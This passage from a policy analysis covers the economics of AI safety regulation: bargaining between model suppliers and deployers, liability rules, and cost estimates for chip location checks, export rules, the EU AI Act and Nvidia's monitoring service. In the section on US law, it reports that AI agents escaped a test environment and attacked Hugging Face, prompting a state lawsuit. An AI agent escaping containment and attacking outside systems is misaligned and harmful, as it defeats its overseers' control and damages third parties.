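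The shortfall can be large. If ρ is 0.5 and the firms do some safety training themselves, the supplier in this example collects only 25% of the examples that would maximize the whole industry's profit if it charges by subscription, and 18% if it charges token fees. However, the firms make up all of the difference with their own training, so the model ends up just as safe, but the industry pays more for that safety. The supplier's spending determines the level of safety only when the supplier does so much training that its customers do none, which happens when it has many customers.

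The firms themselves tend to spend more on safety than is best for the industry as a whole. A safer chatbot lowers one travel agency's costs and lets it take sales from the others, but adds little to the industry's total profit. In the same five-firm example, with β equal to 1, each firm aims for about 50% more safety training than would maximize industry profit. That level isn't necessarily too high for society. Tsoy's main measure of welfare adds consumers' benefits from the product but leaves out harm to them that firms don't pay for.

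### Minimum standards and firms that leave

A government could require every finished product to reach a minimum level of safety. In Tsoy's model, a standard below what the firms already do has no effect, and a stricter one raises safety without reducing the supplier's effort. The supplier may increase its effort, because its training now reduces customers' compliance costs and it recovers part of that saving in fees. Auditing the supplier's AI model instead of the finished products also never lowers total safety.

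The supplier and its customers share the cost of a compliance standard because they bargain over subscription fees. If compliance costs each firm another $100,000 and the supplier has half the bargaining power, fees fall by $50,000 per firm. But a firm will stop using the AI model if compliance costs more than the firm gains from using it. The supplier may also leave the market. Suppose ten customers each gain $1 million and the supplier collects half of the total, or $5 million. If an audit rule forces it to spend $6 million on safety, it will leave, even though the AI model was worth $10 million to its customers. The firms in the formal model are identical, so they would all stop using AI at once, whereas in a real market the smallest would probably stop first.

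A weaker standard could cause a different kind of harm, according to *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025). The paper describes a game between an AI supplier and one specialist, which adapts the supplier's model to a use such as medical screening. The two agree on how to split the revenue before either does any safety work. The supplier then brings safety to a level s₀ at a cost of s₀², and the specialist raises it to s₁ at a cost of (s₁ − s₀)². Revenue equals s₁, so safer products earn more.

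If the supplier and the specialist split revenue equally and there is no regulation, the supplier raises safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it further to 0.5. Each earns a profit of 0.1875. If a regulator requires the specialist, but not the supplier, to reach 0.49, the supplier can do nothing and still collect half the revenue, because the specialist has to do all the safety work itself or leave the market. Safety falls to 0.49, the supplier's profit rises to 0.245, and the specialist's profit falls to about 0.005.

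The loss of safety is tiny here, but it could be larger. With the same costs and a fixed equal split, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to the floor, a fall of up to a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both parties get some of the revenue, some weak floor lowers safety. Weak floors also lower safety in many of their simulations where developers choose performance as well as safety.

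Regulating both parties can reverse the result. If the supplier must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and both profits rise to 0.25. Each party would have liked to promise more work if the other did the same, but without a rule neither could trust the other's promise.

Tsoy finds no backfiring and attributes the difference to the simpler game's quadratic costs and its lack of explicit competition and bargaining. The bargaining seems to matter most. Suppose the numbers are the same, still with quadratic costs and a single specialist, but the supplier and specialist negotiate as Tsoy's firms do. After the supplier has finished its work, they agree on a lump sum that the specialist pays, equal to half of what the specialist will have left after its own safety costs. A supplier that skimps on safety now receives less, because its customer has less left to share. Without regulation,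 safety is then 0.75. A floor below that level changes nothing. A higher floor makes the supplier do more, but if the floor is above 1.5, the supplier leaves the market.

Both arrangements are plausible for AI. A multi-year revenue-sharing deal, signed before the lab trains its next model, resembles the game in which weak rules backfire. A licence negotiated for a finished model is closer to Tsoy's game. A regulator who doesn't know which kind of contract is more common has a reason to set standards for labs as well as for the companies that build on their models.

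### When a compute subsidy is worth its cost

Governments can also pay for part of the work. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) studies subsidies for the computing power used in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on specialized data. Beijing spends 100 million yuan a year on computing subsidies that cover up to 30% of a firm's costs, and Shenzhen's programme covers up to 50%.

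In this model, a supplier first sets one price for fine-tuning and another for using the fine-tuned model. Two competing firms then choose how much data to train on, and afterward set their own prices. More data makes a better product, but the supplier's computing costs and the firms' data-cleaning costs both rise with the square of the amount of data. The subsidy goes to the supplier, which responds by charging less for fine-tuning, so the firms train on more data and consumers get a better product.

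Consumers always gain from the subsidy, but their gain exceeds the government's cost only if computing and data cleaning are cheap enough and the subsidy rate is moderate. When the two firms' products barely compete, costs are low enough if the computing-cost coefficient plus twice the data-cost coefficient is below 1. With coefficients of 0.2 and 0.3, a subsidy covering a third of computing costs gives consumers about $1.13 for each dollar spent. A subsidy covering 60% gives them only 97 cents, because the additional data it pays for adds less and less. If both coefficients are 0.5, even the one-third subsidy returns just 65 cents. A subsidy that returns less than it costs can therefore become worthwhile as computing gets cheaper.

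This test leaves out the profits of the supplier and the firms, so a subsidy that fails it might still benefit the economy as a whole. A bigger problem for compliance infrastructure is that Qian and colleagues model quality that consumers can see and will pay for. Consumers may not notice a better filter against weapons requests, and they certainly won't notice a location check on a chip in Malaysia. A subsidy for those measures would have to cover most of the cost without help from higher demand.

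Nobody has fitted any of these three models to data from AI markets. The bargaining shares and cost coefficients are assumptions, so the results show which way incentives can push but don't predict amounts. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement, which rules out evasion, and covers only ordinary errors that become steadily rarer with more training data. A catastrophe, by contrast, may never have happened before, most of its victims may not be parties to the contract, and the damage may exceed everything the responsible company owns. Liability theory deals with the last two problems more directly.

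### Who should be liable

Tsoy's appendix shows that if a law moves part of the existing liability from customers to their supplier, the supplier raises its fees, and safety spending and profits stay the same. This is another example of Jenkin's principle, and it depends on a contract that also sets how much safety work each customer does. Adding new liability increases safety spending if training can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, it mainly shrinks the market.

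In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi considered accidents between parties who can't easily contract with each other, such as a driver and a pedestrian. He argued that the loss should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the accident at the lowest cost. That party is arguably the chipmaker when a chip is smuggled, because the chipmaker can write one piece of location software for all its buyers. It is more likely the cloud provider when someone runs a cyberattack on rented chips, because the provider can check who the customer is. When a model helps somebody make a biological weapon, it is usually the lab, since neither the chipmaker nor the cloud provider normally reads the requests.

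In many AI accidents, it isn't obvious which party could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use them. The companies that adapt the models know the setting better, but they often have less technical skill, and commercial secrecy keeps them from learning about the risks. The paper argues that responsibility should reflect each party's knowledge, control and contribution to the risk. This is fairer than holding one party responsible, but it requires courts to work out each party's share.

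The economist Steven Shavell compared negligence, under which a firm pays only if it took too little care, with strict liability, under which it pays for any harm it causes. Suppose a filter costs a lab $3 per customer and reduces expected harm to outsiders from $10 to $4. The lab buys the filter under either rule, as long as courts would find it negligent without one. But under negligence, a lab with the filter doesn't pay for the remaining $4 of harm, so its price is too low and it serves too many customers. Under strict liability, it pays the full $7 per customer for the filter and the remaining harm.

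The same reasoning applies to a cloud provider that checks every customer's identity and still rents chips to a criminal with excellent forged papers. The provider owes nothing under negligence, but it would have to pay damages under strict liability and might then rent to fewer strangers. A chipmaker held strictly liable for everything people do with its chips would be responsible for an extremely broad range of harm, most of it beyond its control. Strict liability also gives victims less reason to be careful, unless courts reduce damages for careless victims.

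Negligence is harder to apply when nobody can reconstruct what went wrong. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that AI's complexity can leave victims unable to prove a mistake that probably occurred. Strict product liability was supposed to solve this problem for manufactured goods in the US, but it has moved back towards negligence for faulty designs and warnings. *Acting with AI* (2026) adds that missing evidence isn't neutral when the developer or deploying company controlled the logs. If missing logs help the defendant, a firm has a reason not to pay for good logging. A court could remove that reason by presuming fault when logs are missing.

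Shavell also analyzed firms that can't pay for all the harm they cause. For example, a firm might face a 1% yearly chance of causing a $1 billion disaster, which a $2 million precaution would cut in half. The precaution would save society an average of $5 million a year. But a firm with $50 million in assets can lose only those assets, so the precaution would save it just $250,000 a year on average, and it would not take it. The firm would need at least $400 million in assets for the precaution to pay off under strict liability, but only $200 million under negligence, because a careful firm then escapes liability altogether.

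Shell companies that smuggle chips are an extreme case, since they disappear before anyone can sue them. A neocloud with heavy debts or a new AI lab may also have little to lose. Moving liability to a rich chipmaker would make more money available to victims. In this case, who is liable matters even with perfect contracts, because someone would now pay damages that previously went unpaid. Alternatives include compulsory insurance, which gives insurers a reason to check precautions, and a mandate that applies before any harm occurs. Liability alone gives every company in the chain too little reason to guard against a catastrophe larger than even Nvidia could pay for.

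### How current law assigns liability

The European Union has moved furthest towards strict liability. Its new Product Liability Directive updates rules from 1985, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will then be liable for harm to people even if it was not at fault, but not for money the agent loses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). Contracts still decide who bears many financial losses, and ActuIA reports that the bank JPMorgan leaves an AI agent's losses with the customer.

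The directive counts software as a product, and the maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product. An injured person could therefore sue both the company that sold a medical chatbot and the lab whose faulty model it used, and could collect the full amount from whichever can pay. A chipmaker would be liable if a defective chip caused the injury, but a chip that works as designed is hard to call defective just because it ended up in the wrong country. Only individuals can claim, so a company would have to rely on other law if an AI agent broke into its servers.

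The EU also proposed an AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who wants the EU to try again, discuss the gaps this left. Lawmakers were divided over the idea in October, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

American law is more fragmented. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance, after the company's AI agents escaped from a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards while testing its models. *California sues OpenAI, seeking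 court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that, besides penalties, the state wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards.

If California wins, the order to change OpenAI's practices would work much like a mandate that applies to one company. The complaint names two OpenAI entities and 100 unidentified defendants, but no cloud provider or chipmaker. This choice of defendants fits Calabresi's test, since OpenAI designed the experiment and could have contained it at the lowest cost. The case has just begun, so it doesn't yet establish what labs owe.

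*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions, which allocates fault in certain discrimination cases among developers and deployers according to their relative fault. If courts read this to mean that each firm owes only its own share, a victim loses whatever a bankrupt deployer should have paid. Juries may not apply such rules mechanically. The paper cites research by Best and Donohue, who found that juries were less likely to put most of the blame on a victim when doing so would rule out any compensation.

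Some laws protect firms that take precautions. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives a defence to a firm that discovers its own violation through testing, including deliberate attempts to make its system misbehave. This safe harbour works like a subsidy for testing, but it could also reward superficial tests if nobody examines them closely.

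Since January 2026, American insurers have had the option of adding standard exclusions for generative AI, drafted by the insurance data company Verisk, to general liability policies. A start-up whose policy contains one must pay generative AI claims from its own assets. If those assets are small, it has little reason to pay for precautions that an insurer might have demanded.

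## Cost estimates made before a rule takes effect

Before a rule takes effect, officials, companies and researchers can only estimate its cost. Most published cost figures for AI rules are estimates of this kind, and each covers only part of the total. For example, a budget office counts officials' salaries, while a think tank counts the cost of servers.

### Servers for location checks

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that setting up and running a software-only scheme for several years would cost "under $1 million". This is the most often quoted figure for location verification, though Transformer later applied it to the firmware update alone. IAPS gives arithmetic only for the landmark servers, in a footnote. Each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up, plus $2,000 to $6,500 a year in data-centre fees and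 maintenance. IAPS calls these "extremely tentative back-of-the-napkin calculations" and expects the scheme to need several dozen landmarks at most.

Thirty-six landmarks would cost between $270,000 and $810,000 over three years. At the highest prices, the total would pass $1 million with the 45th landmark. The footnote doesn't include the cost of the engineers who write the firmware, the data-centre staff who keep the firewall open or the investigators who follow up alarms.

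Transformer also attributes to IAPS a much higher estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The estimates differ partly because they seem to describe different networks. The cheaper network only has to show that a chip is not in a restricted country. A few landmarks are enough for all of South America, which is far from China and Russia, and only regions close to those countries need one for each major city or subregion. Locating chips more precisely takes more servers. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) estimates that good accuracy worldwide would take fewer than 500 servers, and that a network aimed only at smuggling routes could be smaller.

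The price per server also differs by a factor of three to ten, and Transformer doesn't explain why. Locked racks and hardened software would account for some of the gap. But a demonstration with Nvidia's H100 chips used servers from Google's cloud, so an operator might be able to rent landmarks cheaply instead of installing them.

To turn these totals into a cost per chip, suppose 500,000 exported chips have to respond to the landmarks for three years. AI Frontiers mentions a deal that sent more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million to Russia, or a little under $37,500 per chip, so $30,000 is a cautious price to assume.

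| Estimate | Cost over three years | Per chip, if 500,000 | Per chip, if 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS, upper limit | $1.0m | $2 | $20 |
| Transformer, low end | $7.5m | $15 | $150 |
| Transformer, high end | $37.5m | $75 | $750 |

For the larger number of chips, even the most expensive network adds only 0.25% to the price. If a small designer had to run its own worldwide network for 50,000 chips, that could add 2.5% to the price, which is a good reason for designers to share a network.

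Resolving alarms could cost more than the servers. Using real network measurements, IAPS found that a limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum might fail to clear honest chips more than half the time. If the exported chips are in 1,000 data centres, each alarm takes an official two weeks to resolve, and each official costs $240,000 a year, alarms at 5% of the sites would cost about $460,000 a year. Alarms at half the sites would require 19 officials and cost $4.6 million a year.

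An operator can reduce false alarms by calibrating the limit to ordinary internet speeds, but that helps smugglers who have a private fibre line. IAPS estimates that such a line costs $100 to $1,500 per mile per month. A line from Kaliningrad in Russia to Gdansk in Poland, about 100 kilometres, would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. Near a border, then, the cost of evasion mainly discourages small smugglers. For a smuggler with ten chips worth $300,000, the cheapest line would cost almost a third of the chips' value every year. Transformer reports shipments of up to 10,000 chips. For a shipment that size, the most expensive line would cost less than 0.5% of the chips' value a year.

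Whether the network is worth its cost depends on how much smuggling it prevents. AI Frontiers cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that smugglers took 100,000 controlled chips into China in 2024. If a network costing $12.5 million a year stopped a tenth of that, it would cost $1,250 for each chip kept out. But the number smuggled could be anywhere from tens of thousands to a million. If it were 20,000, stopping a tenth would cost $6,250 per chip. Both figures are well below the price of the chip, but the one-tenth share is only a guess.

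### Lost sales and tamper-resistant hardware

If the designer makes a profit of $15,000 on each exported chip, the most expensive network in the table costs as much as losing 2,500 of the 500,000 sales, or 0.5%. The IAPS scheme costs as much as losing 67 sales. If the check drove away 2% of foreign buyers, the designer would lose $150 million in profit, four times the highest estimate for the servers.

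This loss occurs only if the designer can't sell the chips to someone else. While demand exceeds supply, an American company may buy the chips a foreign customer refuses, at nearly the same price. Nvidia faces a greater risk later, if supply catches up and foreign customers have already built their software around Huawei's chips.

The evidence that customers would leave is weak. Khalid (2026), in *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing*, cites an August 2026 survey by the U.S.-China Business Council, a trade association. Among its members facing long delays for export licences, 82% said that a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the order. That doesn't mean they lost the sale, and these exporters have an interest in faster licensing. Most of the products were already available in China, which isn't true of the best AI chips, and the survey didn't cover location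 checks. Still, the survey makes the fear of losing business more credible for products with close substitutes.

Tamper-resistant hardware is harder to price because engineers haven't settled on a design that would withstand a well-equipped smuggler. If a protective enclosure cost $300 per chip, or 1% of the chip's price, protecting 500,000 chips would add $150 million.

Delay could cost even more. Transformer reports that major changes to a chip's architecture typically take two to three years, whereas IAPS thinks a software check could be ready in as little as six months. If a designer that exports 500,000 chips a year had to stop exporting for three months while it waited for new hardware, $1.9 billion of profit would be at risk. The actual loss would be smaller because some customers would wait. This is a strong argument for starting with software, even though a determined owner can defeat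 it more easily than hardware.

### What the Congressional Budget Office counted

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) advises Congress on how bills would affect the federal budget. The $12 million in its May 2026 estimate for the Chip Security Act would cover ten officials at $240,000 a year each for about five years. They would finish the regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and write reports to Congress. Landmark servers are not on this list. If the Commerce Department ran a network of these servers at Transformer's highest price, one year would cost more than the CBO's entire estimate through 2031.

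The CBO's document also contains a figure of $214 million. This is the annual threshold in the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act, a law under which the CBO tells Congress when a bill imposes large duties on private companies, and not an estimate of the cost to industry. The CBO found that the Chip Security Act would impose one duty on private companies. Those that make, sell or transfer advanced AI chips without needing a licence would have to give Commerce information on request. The CBO expects this to cost less than the threshold. The cost could be far less, because the CBO thinks the companies already have the information.

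The CBO doesn't count the location checks as a mandate because they are new conditions on a licence that exporters of advanced chips already need, and current law gives exporters no presumption that they will get one. Even if exporters had to spend $500 million a year on secure hardware to keep their licences, the bill's mandate would still be "under threshold". The estimate therefore leaves out most of what exporters would spend.

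The CBO also expects Commerce to deny more licences under the Act. It estimates the effect on fines at less than $500,000 over a decade, but it doesn't estimate the lost sales. At a profit of $15,000 per chip, one denied order for 1,000 chips would cost the designer $15 million if no one else bought them. Lost sales were outside the CBO's job, which was to estimate the effect on the budget and apply the legal definition of a mandate. A supporter who quotes $12 million as the cost of the Act is therefore leaving them out, because that figure covers only staffing.

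### Rules for cloud providers

In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, said that American export rules did not cover providing cloud computing capacity. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). This meant a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it couldn't import.

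In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report when those customers trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. To find out who is foreign, a provider has to ask every customer, including one who rents a small server for $20 a month. A $10 identity check would use up half of that customer's first payment. The proposal allowed exemptions for providers with approved anti-abuse programmes, which would have worked as a small subsidy for providers that already had good controls.

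The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, focuses on large users. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the sender knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. If a data centre starts serving such customers on that scale after the sale, its owner or operator may need a licence. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

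Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 is rated at about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At $2 per chip per hour, a customer renting that many would pay about $13 million a year. A $50,000 investigation of the customer's ownership would cost less than 0.4% of that revenue, so the checks are a much smaller burden relative to sales than they would be for the $20 customer. A data centre would lose more if BIS refused the licence and nobody else rented the chips.

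The threshold also leaves room for evasion. The rule adds together the chips in linked data centres, but a Chinese lab could try to rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected companies. It would struggle to train one large model across them, but it could run many copies of an existing one. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue the service.

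A separate part of the rule requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the required reporting takes place. A Malaysian neocloud may therefore have to wait for a licence while an American competitor building nearby does not. If the two compete for the same customers, the Malaysian company can pass on little of the extra cost, so it has to accept a lower profit or leave the market.

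Official estimates of the burden of such rules can be very small. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* allowed case-by-case review of licence applications to sell certain chips to China. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year and estimated the additional paperwork at 28.3 hours. If that is the yearly total, it comes to about 17 minutes per application.

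Meeting the conditions for a licence requires much more than the 17 minutes it may take to submit a form. Under the rule's text in the Federal Register, the recipient must check its customers rigorously to prevent unauthorized remote access. An independent laboratory must confirm the technical capabilities of every shipment before it leaves the United States. The applicant must also list remote users in China, Russia and several other places. The laboratory's bill alone could far exceed the cost of 17 minutes of the applicant's time. Like the CBO's estimate, the 17-minute figure was made for a narrow legal purpose, in this case to estimate how long people spend giving information to the government.

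### The EU AI Act

The most widely quoted estimates for the EU AI Act come from a 2021 study that Andrea Renda and colleagues at CEPS, a Brussels think tank, prepared with two consultancies for the European Commission. The Act imposes its heaviest duties on high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants. For a system that costs €170,000 to develop, the study put the cost of meeting these duties at €29,277, or about 17%. Human oversight and work on accuracy and robustness made up almost two-thirds of this amount.

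The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, used the study in a 2021 report that predicted a cost of €31 billion over five years. The report added 17% to all spending on AI. CEPS replied that the figure applied only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to make up 5% to 15% of all AI systems. If high-risk systems accounted for 10% of spending, the average addition would be 1.7%. Even this is an upper limit, because the calculation assumes that companies would otherwise do none of the required work, while a careful bank, for example, would test a lending model for errors anyway.

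Another common figure is €400,000 for a small company with one high-risk AI system. It adds the highest estimate for setting up a quality management system, €330,000, to about €71,000 for a year of maintenance. A quality management system is a set of procedures for the whole company, so a company with 50 AI products can spread the set-up cost to €6,600 per product. A medical-device maker probably has one already. But the €400,000 figure is a reasonable warning for a start-up with no procedures and a single €170,000 product. It might spend more on compliance than on development, and it would have few sales from which to recover the money.

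The 2021 study is also of little use for estimating costs at OpenAI or Anthropic, because European lawmakers added the duties for general-purpose models, including the ones behind chatbots, after CEPS had made its calculations. The 17% was calculated for a different product under different duties, so applying it to the cost of training a general-purpose model would be misleading.

The EU's later simplification law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, mainly delayed the high-risk duties. It moved their start from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It also extended some of the concessions for small companies to slightly larger ones. Postponing a cost of €29,277 by 16 months saves a company only about €1,800 at 5% interest. The delay saves more if it gives standards bodies time to publish clear instructions,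 because companies can then avoid paying for work that turns out to be unnecessary.

### How earlier estimates turned out

American truck dealers compared the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) cost forecasts with actual prices after the agency tightened its limits on diesel engine emissions in 2004, 2007 and 2010. Heavy Duty Trucking's *ATD Study* (2012) reports that the EPA had expected the three rounds to add about $5,000 to the price of a truck, but manufacturers' invoices showed increases of more than $21,000. On average, actual increases were two to five times the EPA's estimates.

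The invoices are good evidence of what manufacturers charged. Volvo listed a surcharge of $7,500 on some trucks for the 2007 rules, and Peterbilt added more than $9,200 for the 2010 rules. But the manufacturers' costs may have been lower than the surcharges. With a pass-through of 2, for example, a $21,000 price increase would reflect a cost of $10,500, and the EPA's error would be about half as large. A manufacturer can also offset a large surcharge with a discount on the rest of the truck.

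The dealers' associations produced the study and used it to argue against new fuel-economy rules, but they identified a real cost that an engineering estimate can easily miss. The new engines were less reliable than the EPA had expected, so owners also paid for repairs and lost working days. AI rules could cause similar losses if a faulty location check shut down a compliant data centre.

In a broader comparison of 28 rules, however, Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson, of the research institute Resources for the Future, found that regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 and underestimated that of only three. Their paper, *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000), counted an estimate as accurate if it was within 25% of the later figure. This is better evidence of a general tendency than one series of truck rules, though the sample was limited to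 rules that somebody had studied afterwards.

For rules from the EPA and the American workplace safety agency, the economists found that regulators overestimated the cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a tonne of pollution, about as often as they underestimated it. Total costs, though, were often lower than predicted because the rules achieved less than regulators expected, in part because some firms didn't comply. A location-check rule could look cheap for the same reason. If each check costs $100 and only half of the 500,000 chips ever respond, total spending is $25 million instead of $50 million, but each check still costs $100.

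Unexpected innovation also lowered costs, especially under rules that gave firms a financial incentive and let them choose the method. This is an argument for the June draft of the Chip Security Act, which lets Commerce accept several kinds of check. A rule that specified one enclosure would give engineers less reason to look for a cheaper one.

Location checks would still be affordable for a large chip designer if they cost five times Transformer's highest estimate, an error as large as the worst one the truck dealers found. They would then cost $375 per chip for 500,000 chips, or 1.25% of the chip's price. The designer would lose the same amount if 2.5% of its foreign customers bought from someone else.

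## What AI firms absorb and what they charge for today

Chip monitoring, attestation and safety filters are already in use, so their prices are easier to study than those of mechanisms that exist only in proposed legislation. In most cases the provider does not charge separately for these tools.

### Nvidia's free monitoring service

Fleet Intelligence, the tool that foreign neoclouds must now use, began as an optional maintenance service. Nvidia announced it in December 2025, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia described it then as opt-in software that customers would install themselves, and said its chips had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. Nvidia now offers the service free to anyone who owns, operates or rents its data-centre chips.

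The customer installs a small program on each server. It reads the chips' temperature, power use and errors, and sends the readings to an online dashboard. The program can't change any settings, and its source code is public, so owners can see what it sends. It also runs attestation once a day, or whenever the owner asks, and a server at Nvidia returns a pass or a fail.

Owners have a good reason to install Nvidia's monitoring program even if they don't care about export controls. If it prevents one day of lost work a year on a chip that rents for $2 an hour, the owner earns an extra $48 per chip, or $480,000 across 10,000 chips. Few owners would ever earn that much by showing where their chips are. Nvidia has bundled the monitoring that buyers want with attestation, which they may not want, and attestation takes almost no extra effort once the program is running. Nvidia benefits too, because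 it collects anonymous data on faults across all the enrolled chips and plans to use the data to predict failures.

An opt-in service can't find smuggled chips, since smugglers have no reason to enrol them, and it doesn't narrow the search much either. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 exported chips have been smuggled to China, and honest owners enrol 60% of the rest. Then 43,000 chips are unenrolled, and only 12% of those are in China. If enrolment is compulsory and honest owners enrol 98%, 6,900 chips are unenrolled and 72% of them are in China, a list that an investigator could work through. The same software is much more useful under a mandate, though it costs about as much per chip.

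Attestation works only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Older Hopper chips, including the H100, get only the monitoring. This is a serious gap because Hopper chips made up about 83% of the chips smuggled into China in 2024 and roughly half in 2025, according to estimates in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

The new requirement for neoclouds would have helped in at least one suspected case. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at its sites, according to press reports quoted by Epoch AI. The US Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. No court has established what happened to the missing chips. If Megaspeed had been required to enrol every chip it bought, the gap of about 50,000 would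 have appeared on a dashboard.

The requirement works less well in other cases. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes prosecutions in which front companies and resellers obtained the chips. A rule for neoclouds doesn't cover such buyers unless their server suppliers impose it too.

Nvidia is also paying for more oversight of its own conduct, and it won't bill customers separately for this. In November 2026 it announced a board committee on national security and export controls, and Stanciuc reports that a new compliance chief will answer to the chief executive and the board.

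### Can Nvidia absorb the cost?

Nvidia can easily afford these costs. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, it had revenue of $115.8 billion and an operating profit of $77.5 billion. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products, was 74.8%. Transformer's highest estimate for a network of landmark servers, $12.5 million a year, equals about 21 minutes of that operating profit. Checking 500,000 exported chips at $100 each would cost $50 million, or 0.04% of that quarter's revenue.

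That doesn't mean Nvidia would absorb the cost. A gross margin of 75% implies a price about four times the cost of production. A monopolist with that markup might raise its price by $400 for each $100 of extra cost, by $50, or not at all, depending on the shape of demand and whether it had sold out.

Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers are a bit more informative. They rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's regulatory filing. A company probably wouldn't promise that much unless it expected to sell nearly everything it could get, which points towards the sold-out case.

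But Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports that rising costs have prompted Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for the financial year that begins in early 2027. If the revision means higher prices, as the link to costs suggests, Nvidia can't simply be sold out and already charging all it can, because such a seller would gain nothing by raising prices when its costs go up. Nvidia may have been charging less than it could, or it may expect supply to catch up with demand. In either case, it might pass on a compliance cost too.

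Large supply commitments also make lost sales more expensive. At Nvidia's average margin, losing the sale of a $30,000 chip costs Nvidia about $22,400 if it can avoid the production cost. If it has to pay its suppliers anyway and can't find another buyer, it loses the full $30,000. This gives Nvidia more reason to worry about losing foreign customers than about the price of servers.

The tracking requirement also falls on buyers with relatively little bargaining power. Nvidia earned $60.1 billion in the quarter from hyperscalers (the few largest cloud companies) and $47.5 billion from smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses, a group that includes foreign neoclouds. A hyperscaler that had to install new software could demand a discount, but a small neocloud that needs chips to stay in business probably couldn't.

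### Security features in the cloud

Confidential computing is the cloud feature that most resembles an embedded compliance mechanism. It encrypts and isolates a customer's data even while the chip is processing it, so the cloud provider's staff can't read it. Before sending any data, the customer uses attestation to confirm that the protection is on.

Cloud providers have priced confidential computing in different ways. Amazon launched its version, Nitro Enclaves, in 2020 with no charge beyond the normal rent. Google has listed a separate hourly charge for some of its Confidential VMs, based on processor cores and memory. Microsoft has sold confidential computing through particular types of machine, so the customer pays one price for the machine and the protection. A hospital might pay willingly for the protection to keep patients' records from the cloud provider.

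The main running cost comes from lost speed. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu et al., 2024) found that confidential mode slowed most typical language-model requests by less than 7%, and large models with long inputs hardly at all. The chip itself calculated at nearly full speed, and most of the delay came from moving data between the chip and the server's ordinary processor. Nvidia advertises that its Blackwell chips run at almost the same speed with the protection on or off.

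On an older chip that rents for $2 an hour, a constant 7% loss would cost about $1,200 a year. The most expensive landmark network would cost $25 a year per chip if 500,000 chips shared it. A rule requiring confidential mode on old chips could therefore cost far more than one requiring location checks, though waiting for owners to replace those chips would remove most of the difference.

Confidential computing might not help a regulator much, though. The chip can prove which software it is running, but it also hides the customer's activity from the provider. A provider that has to keep out certain users still needs to check who they are.

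Cloud price lists don't normally include a fee for identity checks. A provider that charged customers $10 to verify their identity could lose some to a competitor, and would have trouble collecting from anyone it turned away. Treating the checks as overhead, like fraud prevention, makes more sense. The recent US rules on remote access will add to this overhead for providers with very large foreign customers.

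### Safety filters at AI labs

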